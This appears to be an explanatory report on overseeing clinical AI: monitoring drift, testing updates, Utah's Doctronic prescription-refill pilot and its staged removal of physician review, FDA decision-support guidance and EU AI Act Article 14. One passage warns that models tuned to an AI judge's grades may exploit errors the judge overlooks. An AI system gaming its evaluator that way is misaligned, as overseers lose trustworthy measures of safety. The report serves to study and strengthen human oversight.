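Averages can also hide clinicians who are getting worse. Penda Health's clinicians improved overall as they used AI Consult, and the share of visits that began with a red warning fell from 45% to 35%. But *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* found that the clinicians who left the most red warnings unresolved got worse towards the end of the study, perhaps because they had disengaged. A hospital should follow up with such clinicians individually, since they may have good reasons for ignoring the warnings.

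Random audits become more important as clinicians see fewer cases. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that if software by itself reports X-rays as normal, there is no radiologist's report to compare with its output. The paper suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software has cleared.

### Why nobody owns the problem

For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists, informatics specialists and legal or policy experts, mostly in the United States. Nearly all knew that models deteriorate, but none described a well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining them. One recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months and was discovered only because a researcher thought the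 data made no sense.

Each group had a reason to think monitoring was someone else's job. A machine-learning researcher felt unqualified to judge how a model worked in the clinic. Interviewees said hospital IT departments were too busy keeping old software running. Several nurses might each notice a strange result without anyone linking the results. One legal expert compared relying on the physician to taking every player except the goalkeeper off a football pitch.

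Owens and colleagues argue that hospitals also have an incentive not to monitor their systems, because they may avoid liability for harm they never knew about. Staff turnover makes monitoring harder, since the engineer who understands a model may leave for a better-paid job.

The interviewees came partly from the researchers' own contacts and may not be typical. But a larger survey, cited in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, also found gaps in monitoring. In that sample, 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after implementing it in 2024, and most of those did not check continuously for drift.

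One interviewee suggested copying the rules for American hospital laboratories, which require each laboratory to appoint a director accountable for the quality of its tests. The director can delegate the work but remains the single point of contact. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation* gives a similar role to an "AI-System Owner". To be effective, the owner needs paid time for monitoring, a deputy for nights and holidays, and the authority to restrict the system without waiting for a committee.

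### Responding to a problem

The hospital should agree on its responses before launch. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for warning and stopping. A plan for the invented sepsis software might look like this:

| Trigger | Immediate response | Before normal use resumes |
|---|---|---|
| The allergy list or vital signs stop arriving | The software prepares no orders and pages the owner | Engineers fix the connection and test it |
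| The alert chart crosses its limit | The owner investigates the same day and restricts the software to showing scores if the cause is unclear | The owner finds the cause and checks accuracy in a sample of patients |
| Reviewers catch fewer than 60% of planted errors | The software stops preparing orders | The hospital reduces reviewers' workload or redesigns the screen, then repeats the test |
| Errors rise after an update | Engineers restore the previous version | The new version passes its tests again |
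| A serious injury may be linked to the software | The owner shuts it down and staff use NEWS2 | The safety committee completes its investigation |

Restricting the system removes its riskiest actions but keeps the rest running, which suits a fault that affects only some patients or functions. Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, works only if an update caused the problem. If the cause is instead new laboratory equipment, the old version will receive the same unfamiliar results. Rollback also requires the old model, its threshold and settings, and a record system that can still supply its inputs. Shutdown is the safest choice when nobody knows the cause, provided that staff can manage without the software.

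The owner must then find the affected patients. If the allergy check failed for ten days, the hospital needs a list of every order the software prepared in that time, which requires logs that go back far enough. Luis and colleagues lost part of their results because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and they extracted one site's data too late.

The owner should find the cause of a problem before deciding whether to repair the input, adjust the threshold or retrain. Retraining first is often a mistake. If a sensor reads 20 mg/dL too high, a model retrained on its readings may become inaccurate once someone repairs the sensor.

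### Testing an update

An updated model can be better on average and still make new mistakes. Suppose the old version catches 57 of 92 sepsis cases and the new one catches 63. The new version may have found 14 cases that the old one missed while missing eight that the old one found. Clinicians should examine those eight before approving the update, in case they all come from one group of patients. Subasri and colleagues found that further training on data from community hospitals made their model steadily worse at academic hospitals, so a vendor's update that improves a model at one site can make it worse at another.

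The hospital can run the new version silently while the old one stays in use, and compare them on the same patients. But this comparison can be unfair to the old version. If its alert leads to treatment that prevents shock, the alert counts as a false alarm, and a new version that gave no alert appears correct. Clinicians should therefore review the cases where the versions disagree and check what treatment each patient received.

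Each test needs new patients, because developers who try ten versions on the same patients and keep the best may choose one that suits those patients by chance. A similar problem arises when an AI "judge" grades another system's answers. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, warn that if developers use the judge's grades to select a prompt or train a model, they may favour errors that the judge overlooks. Every change made this way needs a separate clinical test.

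If the new version passes, the hospital can introduce it on one ward first and keep the old version ready. The hospital should also repeat the planted-error test, because reviewers may have learned to look for mistakes that the new version no longer makes.

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise certain updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan has three parts, shown here for the sepsis software:

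| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | States exactly what may change | Yearly retraining on recent patients, with no new inputs, patient groups or actions |
| Modification protocol | Sets out how the manufacturer will make, test and release each change | Release only if sensitivity is at least 60% in new patients and no age group loses more than five points |
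| Impact assessment | Weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how to control them | Retraining may learn from outcomes that earlier alerts altered, so clinicians review a sample of treated patients |

If an update falls within the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again. Extending the software to children would fall outside this plan and might need a new authorisation. The hospital still has to test each update locally.

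A plan's value depends on what its protocol measures. Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed the FDA's principles for these plans and found that the monitoring described in the principles seems to focus mostly on predictive performance. A model like the one in the radiotherapy example could pass every test of predictive performance, so the protocol should also track how treatment and survival change after each release.

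## Deciding whether case-by-case review can end

If monitoring results look good, a hospital or company may ask to stop having a clinician approve each case. Regulators have received such requests since at least 2018.

### The precedent in eye screening

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), software that screens for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the images. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and it can cause blindness.

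A staff member at a primary care clinic photographs both eyes, and the software reports whether it detects more than mild retinopathy. If it does, the patient should see an eye specialist; if not, the patient should return for screening in 12 months. When the photographs are too poor to read, the software gives neither result, and the operator retakes them, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. If that fails, the operator refers the patient to a specialist.

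*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the software at ten primary care sites. The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy, and compared the software's results with a specialist centre's grading of more detailed images. Of the 819 people who could be analysed, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software detected 173 of them (87%). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%). About one in 23 of the people it cleared had more than mild retinopathy. The software could read the images of 96% of participants. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software, and the company funded the trial.

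A miss rate of 13% would be unacceptable for many autonomous uses, but here the task is narrow and most errors are recoverable. A false alarm leads to an eye examination, and disease that the software misses may be detected at the next screening a year later. The FDA also told clinics not to use the software for patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, who need to see a specialist anyway.

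Results in routine care have been more mixed. Van der Heijden, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) ran an earlier version on 1,415 people in a Dutch diabetes programme. Only 63.5% had images good enough for both the software and three specialists to grade. The software's sensitivity was 91% under one grading standard and 68% under another. A clinic that has to refer a third of its patients because of poor images saves much less work than the American trial suggests.

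The best evidence of benefit concerns access. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21, to an AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic or to the usual referral. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had been examined, compared with 22% of the others. The trial didn't measure whether the AI examinations saved anyone's sight, and the participants were younger than the FDA's minimum age of 22. But the trial compared the software with the care these patients would otherwise have received, which was often no examination.

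### How Utah's refill service works

Utah's Doctronic pilot applies a similar argument about access to a much broader task. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old prescription or pill bottle.
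2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database. If it finds a newer one with a different dose, it refers the case to a physician.
3. The chatbot asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent medical events and overdue laboratory tests.
4. The software either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician.

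Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists see that the renewal came from an AI system and can also send it to a physician.

The service covers 192 drugs, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). They include contraceptives, blood thinners and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. The software may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The list also excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

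That last exclusion is looser than it sounds. According to the same memorandum, kidney tests matter for patients on metformin and liver tests for those on statins, yet the list includes metformin and five statins. It also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests.

### Three phases of review

The agreement removes physicians' review in stages:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
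|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the prescription has gone out |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Autonomous action begins in phase 2, when a physician reviews the prescription only after it is issued. A physician who finds a mistake can still phone the patient, but the patient may already have taken the drug. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that this review must take place soon after the prescription is issued.

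Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that the company samples only 10% of cases in phase 2. Reviewing fewer cases leaves more uncertainty about the error rate. By the rule of three, the upper bound on that rate would be 0.3% after 1,000 reviewed cases without an error, but 3% after only 100.

Seven months after the January 2026 launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase 1. The agreement's initial term was 12 months from signing and could be extended once by up to a year. Such a deadline is a poor reason to change phase, since a slow pilot may have too few cases by then.

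The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before each change of phase but does not set minimum results. One measure is the share of requests that the software approves, which could rise if the software screened requests less carefully. Another is how often physicians agree with it. Utah set firmer conditions for a second company, Legion, whose software renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement over Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000.

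Even those conditions leave some doubt. Legion could pass the first with four disagreements in 250 requests, a result consistent with a true disagreement rate from 0.6% to 4.0%. Still, Utah set the conditions in advance, and it will have to make similar decisions about other companies. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four such pilots, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* refers to about 40 new proposals.

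### What the first five months showed

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its pilot. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

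Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Phase 1 covers 250 patients, so 250 cases is a reasonable guess at the upper end, although some patients came back to renew a second or third drug. With 250 cases, the software would have recommended 180 renewals, and the 95% interval around 91% would run from 86% to 94%. With 100 cases, the interval would run from 82% to 96%. Doctronic would fail Legion's first condition under either assumption.

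With 250 cases, the percentages translate roughly as follows:

| Software's decision | Cases | Physicians' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 180 | 164 approved by the first physician, 11 only by the second, 5 by neither |
| Escalate | 70 | 48 appropriate, 22 overly cautious |

Fierce Healthcare also reports that at least one of two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The second physician reviewed the cases where the first had asked for more information, and usually thought the renewal was fine. But nobody reports a second opinion on the 164 cases that the first physician approved, so the extra review could only raise the approval rate. If the two physicians are interchangeable, the second would have objected to about 11 of those 164 cases, and both would have approved only about 153 of the 180 renewals, or 85%.

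The same numbers help explain the state's comment that physicians agree with the software as often as with each other. On these assumptions, two physicians would agree about 88% of the time, close to the 91%. This suggests that many disagreements reflect differences between physicians, though it doesn't show which physician was right.

A more useful measure for deciding whether to end review is the share of cases needing a physician that the software escalated. Physicians considered 48 escalations appropriate and wanted more information in 16 cases that the software would have renewed. By their judgement, the software escalated 48 of the 64 cases that needed a physician, or 75%. If only the five cases that neither physician approved count as misses, it escalated 48 of 53, or 91%. These percentages don't depend on the guess of 250, provided that the published figures cover all escalations.

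The disagreements seem to have been mild. Doctronic rated each one on a published scale of medical risk, and after about three months the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that none was worse than "minor-to-moderate". Nobody had reported a serious safety incident by then. But physicians had approved every renewal, so the absence of incidents reflects their review as well as the software.

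The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. A physician who reads that a patient has no new symptoms can't tell whether the chatbot's question was clear. Utah has since started an independent review of the data, which was not part of the original plan. To test the interview as well as the decision, independent clinicians would need to speak to some patients and check their medical records.

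### Why 250 cases prove little

Even if the first 250 cases had contained no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three, or 240 errors a year in 20,000 renewals.

That bound applies only to the mix of requests in the sample. With 192 drugs, 250 patients average little more than one per drug. If one request in 20 were for a blood thinner, the sample would include about 12 of them, and 12 error-free cases are compatible with an error rate of up to 22%. Most of the evidence of safety would come from common drugs whose renewal is rarely dangerous.

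Changes to the software can also make the early evidence obsolete. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians considered 31% of escalations overly cautious. In the table, that would ideally spare 22 patients an unnecessary review. But a less cautious version could also skip review for some of the 48 patients who were rightly escalated. Doctronic would need to test the new version on both groups before relying on the old results. State officials said they welcomed overcaution in a new system and weren't rushing to reduce it.

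### The dispute over health records

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected but not why a doctor prescribed them or what has happened since. A full record might show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy, or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug. Critics of the pilot wanted Doctronic to have access to such records, and Utah's May memorandum considers three options:

| Option | Requirement | Main drawback |
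|---|---|---|
| A | No automated renewal without the patient's record or a free telehealth appointment | Patients who can get neither lose access |
| B | Recommend one or the other, and record why a patient declines | Some renewals go ahead without the information |
| C | No new requirement | The gap remains, and the state learns nothing about its causes |

The office recommended option B, arguing that many ordinary renewals also happen without a full record. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill of most non-controlled drugs from the dispensing history alone, and doctors covering for a colleague often approve refills from a queue with little individual review. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so option A could exclude many of the people the service is meant to help.

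The memorandum also contains a good argument against its own recommendation. Like the chatbot, emergency doctors often lack a patient's full record, but they can examine the patient. The chatbot can't, and it mainly renews drugs for chronic disease, where changes over time matter most. The office answers that the list already excludes the drugs for which records matter most, but this is only partly convincing because the list includes metformin and statins.

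For the riskiest drugs, the office proposed something close to option A. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. They would also need current laboratory results on file and a physician visit after about 90 days. The office wanted flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, removed altogether. Setting requirements drug by drug makes more sense than one rule for all 192, because a missing record is much less dangerous for an allergy tablet than for a blood thinner.

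### The case for letting the software act

Supporters of autonomy argue that the alternative to an automated renewal is often no renewal. The memorandum cites an estimate that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. A new patient in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the software can respond within minutes, even at night, and in several languages.

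A refill service could prevent far fewer deaths than the estimated total. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, and that share includes people who can't afford the drug. Both founders also stand to profit if the state lets the software act alone.

Another argument is that the review may have little value. Hurried approval adds cost and delay, and when a system's errors are rare, reviewers can introduce more errors than they remove.

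An invented comparison shows how a regulator could weigh gaps in treatment against wrong renewals. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients who need a renewal, 80 run out of their medicine under ordinary care and 20 do with the automated service. Ordinary care renews 15 prescriptions that it should have stopped, and the service renews 30. The service therefore prevents 60 gaps and causes 15 extra wrong renewals, so it reduces total harm if an average wrong renewal is less than four times as harmful as an average gap. The regulator needs separate numbers for different drugs, because either a gap or a wrong renewal could kill a patient who takes a blood thinner, while both do little harm with a mild allergy drug.

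### The physicians' replies

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a reasonable defence of phase 1, but it doesn't support moving to phase 2.

Physicians mainly object to the idea that a renewal is routine. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told Perrone that patients' medical situations have often changed when they return after six months. For example, someone on a blood thinner may have developed a stomach ulcer. The American College of Physicians argues that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition, and opposes letting AI approve refills without a physician's review at the time. According to Stanford Law School's summary, physicians also use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for preventive care, and automated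 renewal removes that reason to visit.

Some of these objections would apply equally to a doctor who clears a queue of refills without looking at the records. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI in medicine, attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' economic fears. Doctors do have a financial interest in keeping the work, but that doesn't make Smith's example any less plausible.

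Much of the disagreement depends on who uses the service. A patient with no doctor might otherwise stop taking the drug, but a patient whose doctor would have checked their kidneys before renewing it could get worse care from the service. The office acknowledges it doesn't know how users differ from other patients. It could find out by asking each user what they would have done without the service and checking a sample of the answers against medical records.

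Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. Doctronic's main evidence at the time came from 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Diagnosing a new sore throat is a different task from deciding whether it is still safe to give a patient a tenth supply of a blood thinner.

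### What simulated consultations leave untested

Language models now do very well in simulated diagnosis, so a company might cite such results to justify ending review. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's AMIE with 20 primary care physicians in 159 scenarios that actors played by text message. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and its diagnoses were more accurate. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that a Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

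Results like these are strong evidence that a model can reason well about the information in a case, but weaker evidence about how well it gets that information from real patients, who are harder to interview than actors.

Difficult cases are also a poor sample of ordinary work. A refill service mostly sees people whose treatment should continue, and its hardest task is noticing the few whose treatment shouldn't. A model could solve rare diagnostic puzzles and still approve too many renewals because nearly all requests are safe. Simulations end with the diagnosis or plan, so they don't measure whether the patient understood it, took the drug or came back when they got worse.

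### Conditions for moving up a stage

The evidence should come from the same task and the same kind of patients as the proposed use. For a refill service, that means separate results for each group of drugs, with older patients and those with kidney disease well represented. The tests should also use the exact version of the software that will act alone. The regulator could then end review for allergy tablets while physicians continue to approve every blood thinner refill.

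The software should be compared with the care patients can actually get. A doctor with an hour and a complete record would do better than most refill services, but few patients have access to one for a renewal. In a paired test like the AITIC breast-screening trial, the software and a clinic's usual refill process would each decide the same requests without access to the other's decision. Independent physicians with the full records would then judge both. This would measure wrong renewals, but measuring gaps in treatment would require randomly offering the service to some patients and not others.

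Before case-by-case review ends, testers should try to make the software miss cases it should escalate to a physician. They can pose as patients who mention black stools while taking apixaban, give a vague answer about pregnancy or contradict their own prescription history. If testers try 300 such cases and the software escalates them all, the upper bound on its failure rate for similar cases is 1%. Testers should also check that physicians read escalations promptly, because an escalation sent at 23:00 on a Saturday doesn't protect a patient if no physician reads it until Monday.

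Auditing has to continue after the last stage, and a small random sample can miss a serious problem. Suppose the service renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% are wrong. A 5% sample would contain no wrong renewals in about 61% of months, and a 10% sample in about 37%. The auditors should combine results over several months and review a larger share of renewals for the riskiest drugs.

A plan for one group of drugs might look like this, with "serious error" defined in advance:

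| Stage | Physician review | Needed to move up | Reason to move back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal before release | 1,500 renewals without a serious error, and all 300 test patients escalated | Not applicable |
| 2 | Every renewal within 24 hours | A further 3,000 without a serious error | One serious error, or late reviews |
| 3 | A random 10%, and every complaint or hospital admission that staff learn of | Not applicable | One serious error, a new software version or a failed escalation test |

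If reviewers detect every serious error, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.2% at the end of stage 1 and 0.1% for the stage 2 cases. If planted errors show that reviewers catch only 75%, the bounds rise to about 0.27% and 0.13%. A company that finds these numbers too hard to meet can ask for fewer drugs and collect enough cases for them sooner.

Returning to case-by-case review requires enough available physicians. At three minutes each, 1,000 renewals a day take 50 hours of physicians' time. A company that has let its reviewers go can't provide that at a day's notice, so the agreement should require it to keep enough reviewers on call or to limit new requests to the number they can check.

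## Legal duties and responsibility for harm

American device law exempts some decision support from regulation if a clinician can review the basis of the advice, but it doesn't require a clinician to check each output. The EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, but for medical devices that duty starts in August 2028. When a patient suffers harm, courts decide who pays, mostly under older rules on negligence and defective products.

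### The four American criteria

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted software from device regulation if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or monitoring equipment, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result or a clinical guideline.
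3. It supports or advises a health care professional. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The guidance isn't binding, but its examples show which software the FDA intends to regulate.

| Software | FDA's position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists guideline-based orders for adults with pneumonia symptoms | Not a device, if a doctor can review the basis | It offers options |
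| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its rules, if only that option is appropriate | A doctor considers it before acting |
| Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Device | It analyses a signal |
| Detects sepsis from the patient's record and raises an alarm | Device | It gives a specific output for an urgent decision |

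By this reading, the sepsis alert discussed earlier is a device, even though it uses ordinary hospital records. But Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe risk scores in emergency departments as often locally developed and unregulated.

The FDA recommends that developers seeking to meet the fourth criterion state who the software is for and which data it needs, describe in plain language how they built and tested it, and show what is known and missing for each patient. In one FDA example, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and doctors have enough time to consider its advice. It still counts as a device because doctors can't see which data it used, whether the test cases were independent of the training cases, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

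### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. The law firm Covington considers the January revision helpful but not a fundamental shift toward deregulation.

The biggest change is that the FDA now doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In the 2022 version, the FDA expected software to offer a list of options even when only one made sense. Another law firm's summary, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, treats single-recommendation software that meets these conditions as exempt. Covington's narrower reading, that the FDA has kept its interpretation of the law but is choosing not to enforce it, fits the guidance better. A developer therefore has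 less protection than an exemption would give, because the agency could change its enforcement policy. The guidance also doesn't explain how to decide that only one option is appropriate.

The FDA moved most of its discussion of time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. It now reasons that a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The National Law Review notes that some of the old wording remains under the third criterion. Where the discussion sits makes little difference to developers, since software that fails either criterion is a device. The guidance gives no general definition of "time-critical", but in one example, predicting heart trouble in the next 24 hours is a device function. Longer-term predictions can escape enforcement.

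The FDA also moved automation bias to the fourth criterion. It defines the bias to include both following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared, and it expects the bias to be worse in urgent situations. Cooley objects that the agency supports this concern with a single aviation article from 2004. This criticism of the citation is fair, but the planted-error experiments with doctors provide newer evidence of the same problem.

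### Whether doctors review what they can see

The fourth criterion depends on what the software is intended to let a doctor do, so a developer could meet it even if few doctors opened the supporting information. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests, but it sets no minimum share of the software's errors that doctors must catch.

Experiments give little reason to assume that access to the patient's data leads to effective review. In Dratsch's study, radiologists could see the whole mammogram but still often gave a wrong rating after a wrong AI suggestion.

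Suppose doctors open the supporting information in 40% of cases. They catch 70% of errors when they open it and 20% when they don't:

Catch rate = (0.40 × 0.70) + (0.60 × 0.20) = 0.40

If a better explanation raised the catch rate from 70% to 80% in cases where doctors open it, the overall catch rate would rise to only 44%. If doctors instead opened the existing explanation in 80% of cases, and the extra reviews were equally careful, the overall rate would rise to 60%. Developers should therefore measure how often doctors open the explanation as well as how useful it is.

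The FDA doesn't review exempt software before sale, so a doctor's check may be the only independent one unless the hospital does its own testing. That check can be rushed even when the task isn't urgent, because a doctor with 30 routine recommendations to approve before lunch may have no more time for each than a doctor answering an alarm.

### The FDA's plans for generative AI

As of early December 2026, the FDA had not created a separate approval route for generative AI. In August it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that asked for comments by 19 October. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a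 regulated way.

The main idea of the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices is to judge risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper doesn't show how these risks would map onto the FDA's three existing device classes or how much evidence each level would need. The law firm Katten describes a proposed "competency assessment", loosely modelled on physician training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use.

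The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for strong monitoring afterwards. That would be risky if hospitals had to do the monitoring, since none of the experts Owens and colleagues interviewed described a well-resourced plan for it.

A separate pilot called TEMPO already lets some unauthorised digital health devices reach patients. It isn't specific to generative AI. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* sets these terms:

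| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Based in the United States, with about ten expected in each of four clinical areas |
| Patients | People receiving clinician-supervised outpatient care under a federal payment programme called ACCESS, for conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic pain or depression |
| Risk | No potential for serious risk to patients' health, safety or welfare |
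| Rules the FDA may not enforce | Authorisation before marketing, and possibly rules on informed consent and ethics review |
| Evidence | The manufacturer collects and reports data from real use |
| Afterwards | The FDA expects the manufacturer to apply for ordinary authorisation |

Care can be "clinician-supervised" without a clinician approving every output. The FDA announced the first participant in its TEMPO pilot, a glucose programme from Dexcom, in July 2026. By August the pilot had four participants, including an AI service from Limbic that provides cognitive behavioural therapy, MedTech Dive reported. The FDA states in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated whether devices in the pilot are effective for these uses. A hospital should therefore not treat selection for TEMPO as evidence that a product works.

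### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act sets out the human oversight that developers of high-risk systems, whom the Act calls providers, must make possible. The examples below apply the article to the invented sepsis software.

| Provision | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | The order screen shows the score, the inputs and a reject button |
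| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse | The developer plans for staff who use the score on an excluded patient |
| 14(3) | Measures match the risk, autonomy and setting. The developer builds them in, specifies them for the hospital to carry out, or both | The software blocks orders if allergies fail to load, and the hospital provides enough reviewers |
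| 14(4)(a) | Reviewers can understand the system's abilities and limits and watch for faults | They know that it does worse in older patients |
| 14(4)(b) | Reviewers can remain aware of automation bias | Training shows them errors that other doctors missed |
| 14(4)(c) | Reviewers can interpret the output correctly | They know that a score of 31 isn't a 31% risk |
| 14(4)(d) | Reviewers can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output | Rejecting an order takes one click |
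| 14(4)(e) | Reviewers can intervene or stop the system safely | A stop button halts new orders, and staff use NEWS2 |
| 14(5) | Two people verify certain biometric identifications | Does not apply |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures to match the system's risk and autonomy. It doesn't require a doctor to approve every case, and for some uses it could be enough to review only the exceptions. Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, such as override the system's output, but it applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so people could disagree about what a particular system requires.

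The provision on automation bias is weak because it requires only awareness of the bias, and even training in AI didn't prevent the bias in Qazi's trial. A developer could comply by putting a warning in the manual. Testing reviewers with deliberately planted errors would show whether they can overrule the system.

Article 26 separately requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that gives one doctor 240 plans to review in six hours would struggle to show that the doctor has enough support.

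### Medical devices and the new dates

The AI Act applies alongside the EU's Medical Device Regulation. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by an outside body. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment, so most machine-learned decision support will fall under Article 14. Developers can combine the paperwork for both laws.

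The original Act would have applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amendment known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the dates now in force:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
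|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The delay was partly because the technical standards that developers need to demonstrate compliance weren't going to be ready in time, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The Act also has a grace period for systems already in use. Its high-risk duties will generally apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment clarifies who can benefit from the grace period. Developers who plan to retrain a model should check whether retraining would end it.

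Hospitals still have duties before 2028 because medical-device law and national negligence rules already apply. EU data protection law also restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

### One patient, two possible lawsuits

Suppose the 68-year-old woman from the first section is in an American hospital where the sepsis software prepares antibiotic orders for a doctor to sign. In the first version of the case, she is allergic to the standard antibiotic. The software fails to load her allergy list, treats it as empty and prepares an order for that antibiotic. The doctor signs it within ten seconds, and the patient has a severe reaction.

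In the second version, she has no allergy and the software is right to prepare the order. The doctor attributes her fast pulse to blood loss, rejects the order and doesn't return, and she dies of sepsis.

To win a negligence claim, an injured patient or her family must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the injury. Against the developer, they may instead argue that the software had a defective design or inadequate warnings. Details vary by state, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

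| Defendant | Doctor followed wrong advice | Doctor overrode correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The strongest claim, because the software treated missing data as reassuring | Weak, because the software was right, unless a confusing screen led to the rejection |
| Hospital | Usually answers for a doctor it employs. It may also be at fault if it knew the connection was unreliable or gave reviewers too little time | Usually answers for the doctor. It may also be at fault if too few staff were on duty to reassess her |
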